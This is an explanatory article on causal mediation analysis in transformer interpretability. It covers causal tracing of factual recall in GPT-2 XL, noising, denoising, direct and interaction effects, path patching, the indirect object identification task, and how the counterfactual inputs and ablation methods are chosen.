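# Causal mediation analysis of groups of neural network activations, beyond factual recall

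## Activations, interventions and the causal tracing of facts

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through some variable in between. For example, a drug may prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure, and a mediation analysis estimates the share of the effect that passes through blood pressure. In a neural network, the cause is the input, the outcome is some property of the output, and the variables in between are activations, the numbers and vectors that the network computes internally. Networks suit this kind of study unusually well because an experimenter can set any activation to any value and run the rest of the computation again, whereas nobody can hold a patient's blood pressure at exactly the value it would have had without the drug.

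The method grew out of work on causation by the philosopher David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) date its popularity among language-model researchers to 2020, when Vig and colleagues used it to measure the causal effects of individual neurons and attention heads. The best-known application, in 2022, traced where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. Understanding that experiment requires some knowledge of how transformers work, the type of network behind most current language models.

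### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, called the token's embedding. A stack of layers then adds to these vectors. GPT-2 small, which is tiny by today's standards but still used in research, has 12 layers, and GPT-2 XL has 48.

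The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP (a multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), and both add their output to the stream. For the token at position $i$, layer $l$ does this:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the output of the attention block and $m$ the output of the MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries information between all the layers. Whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer, unless one of them subtracts it.

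Attention blocks move information between positions. Each block has several attention heads working in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, or 144 in total. For each position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, then adds the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W$ to the residual stream at $i$. Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $W$ is a matrix, learned in training, that determines what the head copies from $x_j$ and in what form. In GPT-type models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

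An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, which gives the values of the layer's neurons. Each neuron then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the neuron's value. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports a common comparison with memory lookup, in which a neuron detects a pattern in the stream and contributes the associated content.

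After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from a normalisation step, with a term for every head, every MLP layer and the original embedding. A component is any part whose output an experimenter can replace, such as a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. The terms don't fully show which components matter, because each term includes only what a component adds to the output directly. If a head in layer 3 matters because a head in layer 9 uses its output, the layer 3 head's term leaves out that effect.

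### What a probe leaves open

Before interventions became common, researchers mostly studied activations with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of a model that stays fixed. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may or may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limitation to the fact that the probe's accuracy depends on the activations and the property but not on the model's own predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that an activation can easily hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

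A probe can find information that has no causal role in a network's output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a small network built for the purpose. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from trained models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes recover the nesting depth, a distance, and the bracket on top of the stack (the last one still open) from the models' activations. Performance barely changes when the directions that encode depth and distance are deleted from the residual stream, but it collapses when attention to the top-of-stack bracket is blocked.

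Probes can also miss activations that affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the tokens that cover the objects changes the answer, although probes find little information about the count there. In the final layer, a probe can read the count from these tokens, but replacing their activations no longer changes the answer. The experiments also show that interventions identify which activations influence a prediction but not what information those activations carry.

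### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigates which activations in GPT-2 XL determine whether it gets a fact right. For example, the model should continue the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The paper's procedure, causal tracing, runs the model three times.

In the clean run, the model processes the unaltered prompt and the experimenters store all the activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (here, those of "The Space Needle"), with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The model then usually gives the right answer little probability. The restored run starts with the same noised embeddings, but at one token position and one layer the experimenters put back the vector stored in the clean run and let the model compute everything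 after it as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, restoring that single vector was enough to recover the answer despite the noise. The score is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one residual-stream vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered an average of 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss.

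High scores clustered in two places. The late site, at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, was expected, since the model's prediction comes from this position and restoring its final vector must bring back the original answer in full. The new finding was the early site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, well before the model has to produce anything. Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention blocks separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. At the early site, MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points and attention only 1.6, while at the late site attention had a larger effect than MLP outputs.

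They also ran a control on which much of their argument rests. They again restored single vectors at the subject token, but froze the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring one in the higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing attention made no comparable difference. So the low-layer vectors had mattered because of how the middle-layer MLPs processed them. Meng and colleagues therefore hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored properties to it, and that attention in the upper layers then copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

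The averages hide some exceptions. When the model recalls who makes "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", not the last word of the name. Recalling the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" does not depend on "Electric" either. A more serious problem is that the model may not be recalling many of the known facts. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 known-fact prompts associated with the original result. They judged that 510 probably let the model succeed by a shortcut, such as guessing Sweden for a Swedish-sounding name, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. They then built cleaner datasets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. For exact recall, tracing again pointed to the middle MLPs, but guesses and shortcuts depended heavily on late MLPs at the last token. A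 trace may therefore locate a different process from the one the experimenter thinks the prompts elicit.

### The same traces in later models

Later studies have mostly found the early site again, though less cleanly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the traces on Google's Gemma-2-2B. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the familiar pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model derived from one, attention in the earliest layers outweighed the MLPs. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that early attention contributed in Qwen too, but less than the MLPs. Choe, Cho and colleagues' main results come from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and Park and Jo's from one with 7 billion, but it is unclear whether size explains the difference.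 Park and Jo also found both sites in two masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens using the text on both sides, though the peak was weaker and more diffuse.

The pattern holds up fairly well across languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) traced facts about capital cities in four models of 27 billion parameters or more and found them in similar layers whatever the language of the prompt. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) found the early site in two multilingual models, EuroLLM and mT5, but not in a third, XGLM. In all three, MLPs as well as attention played a role at the late site. The pattern is weakest for speech. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) tested SpiritLM, a model that accepts both text and audio,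 and found the usual traces for written prompts but only faint, diffuse ones when a synthetic voice spoke the same prompts.

### Beyond facts

The three runs can also be used to study behaviours other than factual recall. The procedure requires a clean input, a counterfactual input, a set of activations and a measured outcome. The model shows the behaviour on the clean input, and the counterfactual input is a changed version on which the behaviour is absent or different. Adding noise is only one way to make the change. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for explaining these methods to non-experts, pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". If placing an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference in that context. One can also put counterfactual values into a clean run,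 which may give a different result.

Geiger and colleagues give an example that involves arithmetic rather than factual recall. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that it computes the sum of the first two at a particular location. We can test this by running the network on 1, 2, 3 while setting that location to the value it takes on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6, and any other output is evidence against it.

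Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. "Causal tracing" and "activation patching" are other names for roughly the same technique, which runs a model on one input while giving chosen activations the values they take on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list all three names as synonyms, but usage varies a little. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses "causal tracing" only for the version with random noise. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the other two names as equivalent, but notes that some authors also use "patching" for quite different changes to activations.

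The chosen activations form the mediator set, whose share in the effect is being measured. The set can be one vector, as in the Space Needle example, every head in a layer, or a few dozen neurons scattered through the model. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone allow $2^{144}$ different sets, about $2 \times 10^{43}$. An effect of the whole set need not belong to any one member. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, studied models in which each MLP layer consists of many "experts", only a few of which are active for any token. Restoring such a layer at the last token brought back part of the model's preference for the right answer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a single expert accounted for about half of that recovery. In Mixtral-8x7B, the most promising expert did worse than other active experts in its layer, and only the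 pair that the model had selected stood out from other possible pairs.

Much of the work on sets of components uses a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and it gives the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task, presumably because it requires the right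 name to be more probable than every other token, not just the other name.

The task also makes it easy to construct a counterfactual input. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence makes any one of them the right answer.

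## Total, direct and indirect effects of a set of activations

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a drug that gives some patients headaches. These patients tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug's total effect is the change in recovery when patients receive it, including any change due to the aspirin they then take. If the manufacturer removes the side effect, patients will take less aspirin. To predict whether the drug will still work, the manufacturer needs to know how much of the total effect comes from the drug itself and how much from the aspirin.

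Pearl defines the controlled direct effect as the difference in outcome between treated and untreated patients when all of them take the same dose of aspirin. This effect varies with the chosen dose, and it doesn't answer the manufacturer's question, because real patients take different amounts. Pearl therefore also defines a natural direct effect, in which each treated patient takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. The two effects differ for a patient who takes aspirin only when treated and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is then zero, but the controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is nonzero.

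An indirect effect has no controlled version, because fixing the aspirin dose at any level does not stop the drug from acting directly. The natural indirect effect is the change in recovery when each patient goes without the drug but takes the aspirin that he or she would have taken with it. That change must come from the aspirin. Each patient is untreated in one respect and treated in another, which never occurs in ordinary life. Activation patching produces the same kind of combination inside a network.

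### Four runs of the model

Let $a$ be the clean input, $a'$ the counterfactual input and $M$ the mediator set. $Y$ is the measured outcome, for example the logit difference. Write $M(a')$ for the values that the activations in $M$ take when the model processes $a'$. Then

$$Y(a, M(a'))$$

is the outcome when the model runs on $a$ while $M$ takes its values from $a'$. An experimenter obtains it by activation patching, with values stored from a run on $a'$. Overwriting $M$ with the values it would have taken anyway changes nothing, so $Y(a, M(a))$ is just $Y(a)$.

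With two inputs there are four possible outcomes:

| | $M$ has its clean values | $M$ has its counterfactual values |
|---|---|---|
| **The model runs on the clean input** | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ |
| **The model runs on the counterfactual input** | $Y(a', M(a))$ | $Y(a')$ |

Each effect is a difference between two of them:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(a) - Y(a') \\
\text{noising effect} &= Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \\
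\text{denoising effect} &= Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') \\
\text{direct effect} &= Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')
\end{aligned}
$$

The noising effect is the behaviour lost when $M$ is set to its counterfactual values in a run on the clean input, and the denoising effect is the behaviour regained when $M$ is set to its clean values in a run on the counterfactual input. The direct effect is how much the behaviour changes when the input changes but $M$ is held at its counterfactual values, so it includes every path from input to output that avoids $M$. The causal tracing score of Meng and colleagues is a denoising effect.

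In these definitions, $M$ can be any set of activations. Pearl notes that most of his results hold for any set of intermediate variables. If $M$ is empty, its noising and denoising effects are both zero. If $M$ is the entire residual stream after some layer, at every token position, all later computation depends on the input only through $M$, so both effects equal the total effect and the direct effect is zero.

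If $M$ spans several layers, $M(a')$ denotes the values that all its members take in a single run on $a'$. Suppose that $M$ contains a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 9. In the noising run, the layer 9 head outputs its stored value, regardless of what it would have computed from the altered layer 3 head. The layer 3 head can still influence the output through components outside $M$, but not by changing the layer 9 head's output. This is one reason the effect of a set differs from what its members' separate effects would suggest.

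### The nurse and the man

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to gender bias in GPT-2. They gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Their outcome is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by that of the pronoun that fits it. A ratio of 1 would mean no bias on this measure.

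After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. Vig and colleagues measure effects relative to the original ratio, because the ratios vary greatly from one prompt to another. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is therefore

$$\frac{13.1 - 0.14}{0.14} = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6.$$

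The unrounded ratios give 93.8. Either way, changing one word makes the ratio more than 90 times as large.

To find how much of this effect passes through a set of neurons, we run the model on "The nurse said that" but give those neurons, at the position of "nurse", the values they take for "man". Suppose, as an invented example, that the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.42. The indirect effect through the neurons is then $0.42/0.14 - 1 = 2$, a small part of the total effect of 92.6. For the direct effect, we run the model on "The man said that" and hold the same neurons at their values for "nurse".

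### Why noising and denoising disagree

It would be convenient if the direct and indirect effects always added up to the total. Pearl shows that they do in linear models. Transformers are not linear, and the effect of changing $M$ can depend on what the rest of the model is doing. The interaction measures this dependence:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{interaction} &= \text{noising effect} - \text{denoising effect} \\
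&= Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')
\end{aligned}
$$

By definition, then, the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. The total effect follows in one more step. Adding the noising effect to the direct effect cancels the term $Y(a, M(a'))$ and leaves $Y(a) - Y(a')$, which is the total effect. Replacing the noising effect with its two parts gives

$$\text{total effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{direct effect} + \text{interaction}.$$

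The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele published this three-part split in 2013, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives it for transformer components. Medical statisticians call the last term "mediated interaction", and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes it as the same combination of four outcomes.

*The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* illustrates the difference between these terms. Smoking may widen the venules (small veins), and wider venules may contribute to strokes. If they do so even in people who don't smoke, that part of smoking's effect is purely indirect. If wider venules cause strokes only in people who smoke, the effect is part of the interaction.

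The same four outcomes can be grouped in another way:

$$\text{interaction} = \big[Y(a) - Y(a', M(a))\big] - \big[Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of switching the rest of the model while $M$ has its clean values, and the second is the effect of the same switch while $M$ has its counterfactual values. So the interaction also measures how much the effect of the rest of the model depends on $M$, and there is no obvious reason to attribute it to only $M$ or only the rest of the model. A noising effect of $M$ includes all of the interaction, while a denoising effect includes none of it.

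Two toy models show how much the results can differ. In both, $M$ and the rest of the network each carry a 1 on the clean input and a 0 on the counterfactual input. One model outputs 1 only if both carry a 1, while the other outputs 1 if either does. For comparison, the table also includes a linear model that outputs the sum of the two values.

| Model | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ | $Y(a')$ | Noising | Denoising | Interaction | Direct |
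|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When a behaviour needs both $M$ and the paths that bypass it, removing $M$ destroys the behaviour, but restoring $M$ alone does not bring it back. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and only the drug and the activated protein together cure the disease. The drug has no direct effect, and giving an untreated patient the activated protein has no effect either, so the drug's total effect is entirely interaction.

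When either $M$ or the rest of the network is enough to produce the behaviour, the results reverse. Removing $M$ has no effect, because the rest of the network still carries a 1, and restoring $M$ brings back the whole behaviour. An experimenter who used only noising would conclude that $M$ plays no part, while one who used only denoising would conclude that it explains everything. Both would have measured an effect correctly, but the share of the effect that passes through $M$ has no single value here.

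Something close to this happens in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head on the IOI task, using counterfactual prompts with three unrelated names. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the heads that copy the right name to the output, has a denoising effect of 2.575 on the logit difference, the largest of all 144 heads. Its noising effect is only 0.294, the twelfth largest. The interaction is −2.281, so this head contributes far less when the rest of the model already has the clean input.

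Heimersheim and Nanda explain such gaps by comparing circuits to AND and OR gates, which correspond to the two toy models. But the sign of the interaction alone doesn't identify the gate. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found two heads that push the model towards the wrong name, with denoising effects of about −0.8 and −1.6. Their interaction is positive, which here means that the heads do less harm in a clean run, not that the behaviour needs them.

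In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that the interaction, which they say statistical analyses often treat as a nuisance, can carry useful clinical information. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of interactions in neural networks. Measuring the interaction takes only one more patched run per set and pair of inputs than measuring the noising effect alone. In some settings the interaction is small. Vig and colleagues assumed there was none, and their data for attention heads roughly supported the assumption.

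### One name for two effects

Pearl and VanderWeele define "natural indirect effect" differently, which causes a lot of confusion in this literature. If the clean input counts as the treatment, Pearl's natural indirect effect is the denoising effect, the change in output when the input stays corrupted and only the mediator is set to its clean value. VanderWeele's is the noising effect, the change in output when the input stays clean and only the mediator is set to its corrupted value. VanderWeele calls the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect".

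The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined a pure direct effect and a total indirect effect in 1992, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). Pearl adopted their definition of the pure direct effect in 2001 but called the effect "natural". *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by using both words, so that a natural indirect effect is either "pure" or "total". Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, and noising measures the total indirect effect.

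The choice of treatment adds a second ambiguity. In a drug trial, the treatment is obviously the drug. In a pair of prompts, either one can play that role, and swapping them changes what each definition refers to:

| | Clean input as the treatment | Counterfactual input as the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Pearl's natural indirect effect** | denoising effect | minus the noising effect |
| **VanderWeele's natural indirect effect** | noising effect | minus the denoising effect |

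The minus signs appear because the swap reverses the direction of the change. For example, Pearl's version with the counterfactual input as the treatment is $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a)$.

Vig and colleagues follow Pearl and treat the change from "nurse" to "man" as the treatment. The behaviour they study, the stereotyped pronoun, appears on the "nurse" prompt, so that prompt is the clean input. Their natural indirect effect therefore comes from a noising run, apart from the sign and the division by the original ratio. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele and treat the clean input as the treatment. Their natural indirect effect also comes from a noising run, because the two papers differ both in which input they call the treatment and in how they define the effect, and these differences cancel out. It is safer to ignore the name of an effect and check which input the model runs on in the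 patched run and which input supplies the inserted values.

### Why a network is easier to study than a patient

A researcher can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug at the same moment, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. The problem is worse for indirect effects. To measure one in a single patient, a doctor would have to give the drug, note how much aspirin the patient takes, undo the treatment completely, and then give that amount of aspirin without the drug. Even a perfectly randomised trial doesn't do this, because it puts each patient in only one group.

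Medical researchers therefore estimate averages and rely on assumptions. In the simplest case, where nothing else influences both the variables involved, Pearl derives this formula for the average natural indirect effect, with $a$ as treatment and $a'$ as no treatment:

$$\sum_m E[Y \mid a', m]\,\big(P(m \mid a) - P(m \mid a')\big)$$

The formula takes the average outcome of untreated patients at each level $m$ of aspirin and weights it by how much more common that level becomes under treatment. It works only if a patient's aspirin intake under treatment is unrelated to how the same patient would respond to a given amount of aspirin without treatment, and randomisation can't guarantee this. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) also has to assume that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds.

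None of this is necessary for a neural network because, as Vig and colleagues point out, an experimenter can run it on the same sentence under any intervention. Its weights don't change between runs, so each run starts from the same state. The four runs therefore give the exact total, direct, noising and denoising effects for that pair of prompts, without a statistical model. Uncertainty arises only when the experimenter generalises from the tested prompts to others.

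### Effects along particular paths

All the effects so far cover every route through a set of activations, but often the effect along one route is more interesting. A head in layer 3 may affect the answer because a particular head in layer 9 uses its output, or in some other way. The noising and denoising effects of the layer 3 head can't distinguish these cases.

Pearl defines path-specific effects for this purpose. We represent the model as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable that depends on it, and select the arrows whose influence we want to measure. The selected arrows transmit the change from $a'$ to $a$ as usual, while every other arrow transmits the value that its source variable would have had under $a'$. The path-specific effect is the total effect in this modified model.

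For a small example, let the input feed an early head $E$ and a late head $L$, and let $L$ also read the output of $E$. Both heads, as well as the input itself, influence the outcome. The effect along the single path from input to $E$ to $L$ to outcome is

$$Y\big(a', E(a'), L(a', E(a))\big) - Y(a').$$

The late head receives the clean output of $E$, while the final computation receives the counterfactual one, so $E$ must have two values at once. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their story. More exactly, the change reaches a recanting witness along selected arrows, and one path from it to the outcome is selected while another is blocked.

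Their main example is the AIDS drug AZT. It can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. The drug, the pneumonia, the antibiotics and the painkillers all affect survival directly, but the headaches do not. Suppose we want to know what AZT would do if the antibiotics influenced survival as though no one had received AZT. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it must take its AZT value when it affects survival directly and its no-AZT value when it determines the antibiotics. The same question about painkillers creates no such conflict, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

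Avin and colleagues proved that experiments on a population cannot determine a path-specific effect if there is a recanting witness. If there is none, experiments suffice, provided that no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the absence of a recanting witness as a consistency rule, under which each arrow leaving the treatment may carry only one treatment value.

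The proof rests on a simple counterexample. Imagine three equally common types of patient and a side effect that each patient either gets or doesn't get:

| | Model 1, untreated | Model 1, treated | Model 2, untreated | Model 2, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **Type 2** | yes | no | yes | no |
| **Type 3** | yes | no | no | no |

In both models, two thirds of untreated patients and one third of treated patients have the side effect, so any trial gives the same result for both. But the treatment changes the outcome for everyone in model 1 and only for type 2 patients in model 2. A path-specific effect with a recanting witness depends on how often the two values differ within the same patient, and a trial measures only one of the two values in each patient. Statisticians are still looking for alternatives. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin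 path-specific effects* (2026), for example, studies a family of substitute effects.

In a transformer, the residual stream that enters a layer feeds each head in that layer and also continues past the head to all later layers. Isolating what passes through one head requires the stream to have its clean value where the head reads it and its counterfactual value where it bypasses the head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the architecture creates such a recanting witness for every component. They also show that a denoising run meets this requirement exactly, because it inserts the head's clean output while the stream and the other heads in the layer keep their counterfactual values. The denoising effect is therefore the path-specific effect through the head with every bypass blocked. The noising effect adds the interaction between the head and its bypass.

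Experimenters can compute these effects in a network despite the proof by Avin and colleagues. The counterexample relies on a patient's type being hidden. A network has no hidden type, and the experimenter can read the same activation on both inputs. To measure the effect along the path from $E$ through $L$, experimenters run the model on the counterfactual input with the clean output of $E$ inserted, and store the resulting output of $L$. They then run the model on the counterfactual input again and insert only the stored output of $L$, so everything else receives the counterfactual output of $E$. Researchers call this path patching.

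Paths interact just as sets of activations do, so the size of a path's effect depends on the state of the other paths. If we switch the paths from clean to counterfactual one at a time and record the change at each step, the changes always sum to the total effect. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* sets out this procedure for four paths. However, the change recorded for each path can depend on the order of switching. In the toy model, the part switched first gets the whole effect when both parts are needed, and the part switched last gets it when either suffices.

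The other difficulty is the number of paths. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of the 12 heads or bypass them all, and then go through the MLP or bypass it. That makes 26 options per layer and $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, paths through the 12 layers, even without counting token positions. This is too many to measure one by one, so an experimenter has to group activations or paths first.

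## The counterfactual input, the inserted values and the outcome measure

Before grouping activations or paths, an experimenter has to decide what to compare the clean input with, which values to insert and how to measure the output. Each decision can change which activations seem to matter.

### Choosing the contrast

Noising and denoising effects depend on the difference between two inputs. If an activation has the same value on both, then $M(a) = M(a')$, so patching it changes nothing. Both effects are then zero, even if the model could not produce the behaviour without that activation.

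Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations carry information about the language of the sentence, the landmark and the kind of answer that should follow. Patching with activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the activations that depend on the landmark, while patching with an Italian version of the prompt finds those that depend on the language. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can't reveal the components that make the model answer with a country, because the model uses them for both prompts.

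Multiple-choice questions allow two contrasts of this kind. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, change either the letter of the correct option or its content. Their results suggest that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B first select an option and later look up its letter, so the two contrasts may identify different stages of answering.

### Swapped names and three different names

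On the IOI task, the choice of contrast determines whether the analysis detects whole groups of heads. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small solves the task in roughly three steps. Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads detect that a name occurs twice, and where. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name. Name-mover heads then copy the name they attend to, now usually the correct one, to the output.

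For the clean prompt about Mary, John and the drink, the table adapts some of the changes that Heimersheim and Nanda list:

| Names in order | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Mary, John, John (clean)** | Mary | |
| **Mary, John, Mary** | John | the right name and its position |
| **John, Mary, Mary** | John | the right name but not its position |
| **Mary, John, Tom** | none | whether a name occurs twice |
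| **Anna, Peter, Tom** | none | all the names, and whether one occurs twice |

When the names swap roles, as in the second row, the model still carries out all three steps. It detects the repeated name, avoids it and copies the other one, which is now "John". Comparing this input with the original therefore identifies activations that determine which name is right. When all three names differ, as in the last row, the first step has no repetition to signal to the S-inhibition heads.

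This lets noising detect the first step. With three different names, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 5 in layer 5, an induction head, had the second-largest noising effect of all 144 heads, at 1.08 on the logit difference. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads would make the top 26, the number of heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

Denoising misses the same heads even when the prompt has three different names. The denoising effect of head 5 in layer 5 is only 0.02. Restoring its clean output in a run on the Anna, Peter and Tom prompt brings back a signal about a repeated name, but the prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for the name movers to copy. All nine heads in the first step rank in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5 in layer 5 ranks that high by denoising.

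The results also depend on which names the experimenter changes. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda measured denoising effects with several kinds of corruption. When they corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name, they missed at least two of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first two names instead, nearly every variant of the method found all three name movers, but none found the S-inhibition heads.

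The results are not always so sensitive to the choice of counterfactual input. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four kinds for ESM-3, a protein model that can detect repeated segments. The choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism inferred from it. For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt, which show what each component responds to. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend varying everything it is supposed to handle. Benchmarks need a fixed choice, so the benchmark described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) supplies a particular counterfactual input for every example.

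### Choosing the values to insert

The simplest option, zero ablation, sets the chosen activations to zero and lets the model compute the rest. It requires no second prompt, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a neuron's value is normally around 5, setting it to zero causes a large disturbance rather than switching the neuron off.

Mean ablation replaces each activation with its average over many inputs. This preserves the activation's usual level and removes its variation between inputs, but the average may still be a value that no input produces. Because the average doesn't come from a counterfactual run, mean ablation defines neither a denoising effect nor an interaction, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out.

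Mueller and colleagues describe both kinds of ablation as having high recall but low precision. Both ablations remove everything a component carries, so they can show that the model needs some of it, but not which part. They may also disrupt computations unrelated to the behaviour.

Because causal tracing uses noise, the experimenter doesn't have to write a second prompt, but the result depends heavily on how strong the noise is. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer.

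The last option is to take the values from a matched prompt, in which the experimenter replaces a few tokens with similar ones and keeps the length the same so that the positions line up. To study subject-verb agreement, for example, one can compare "The key" with "The keys" and measure the preference for "is" over "are". Mueller and colleagues consider this method precise but low in recall, since it finds only what differs within the pair. The pairs also take careful work to write, and the method suits two-way contrasts best.

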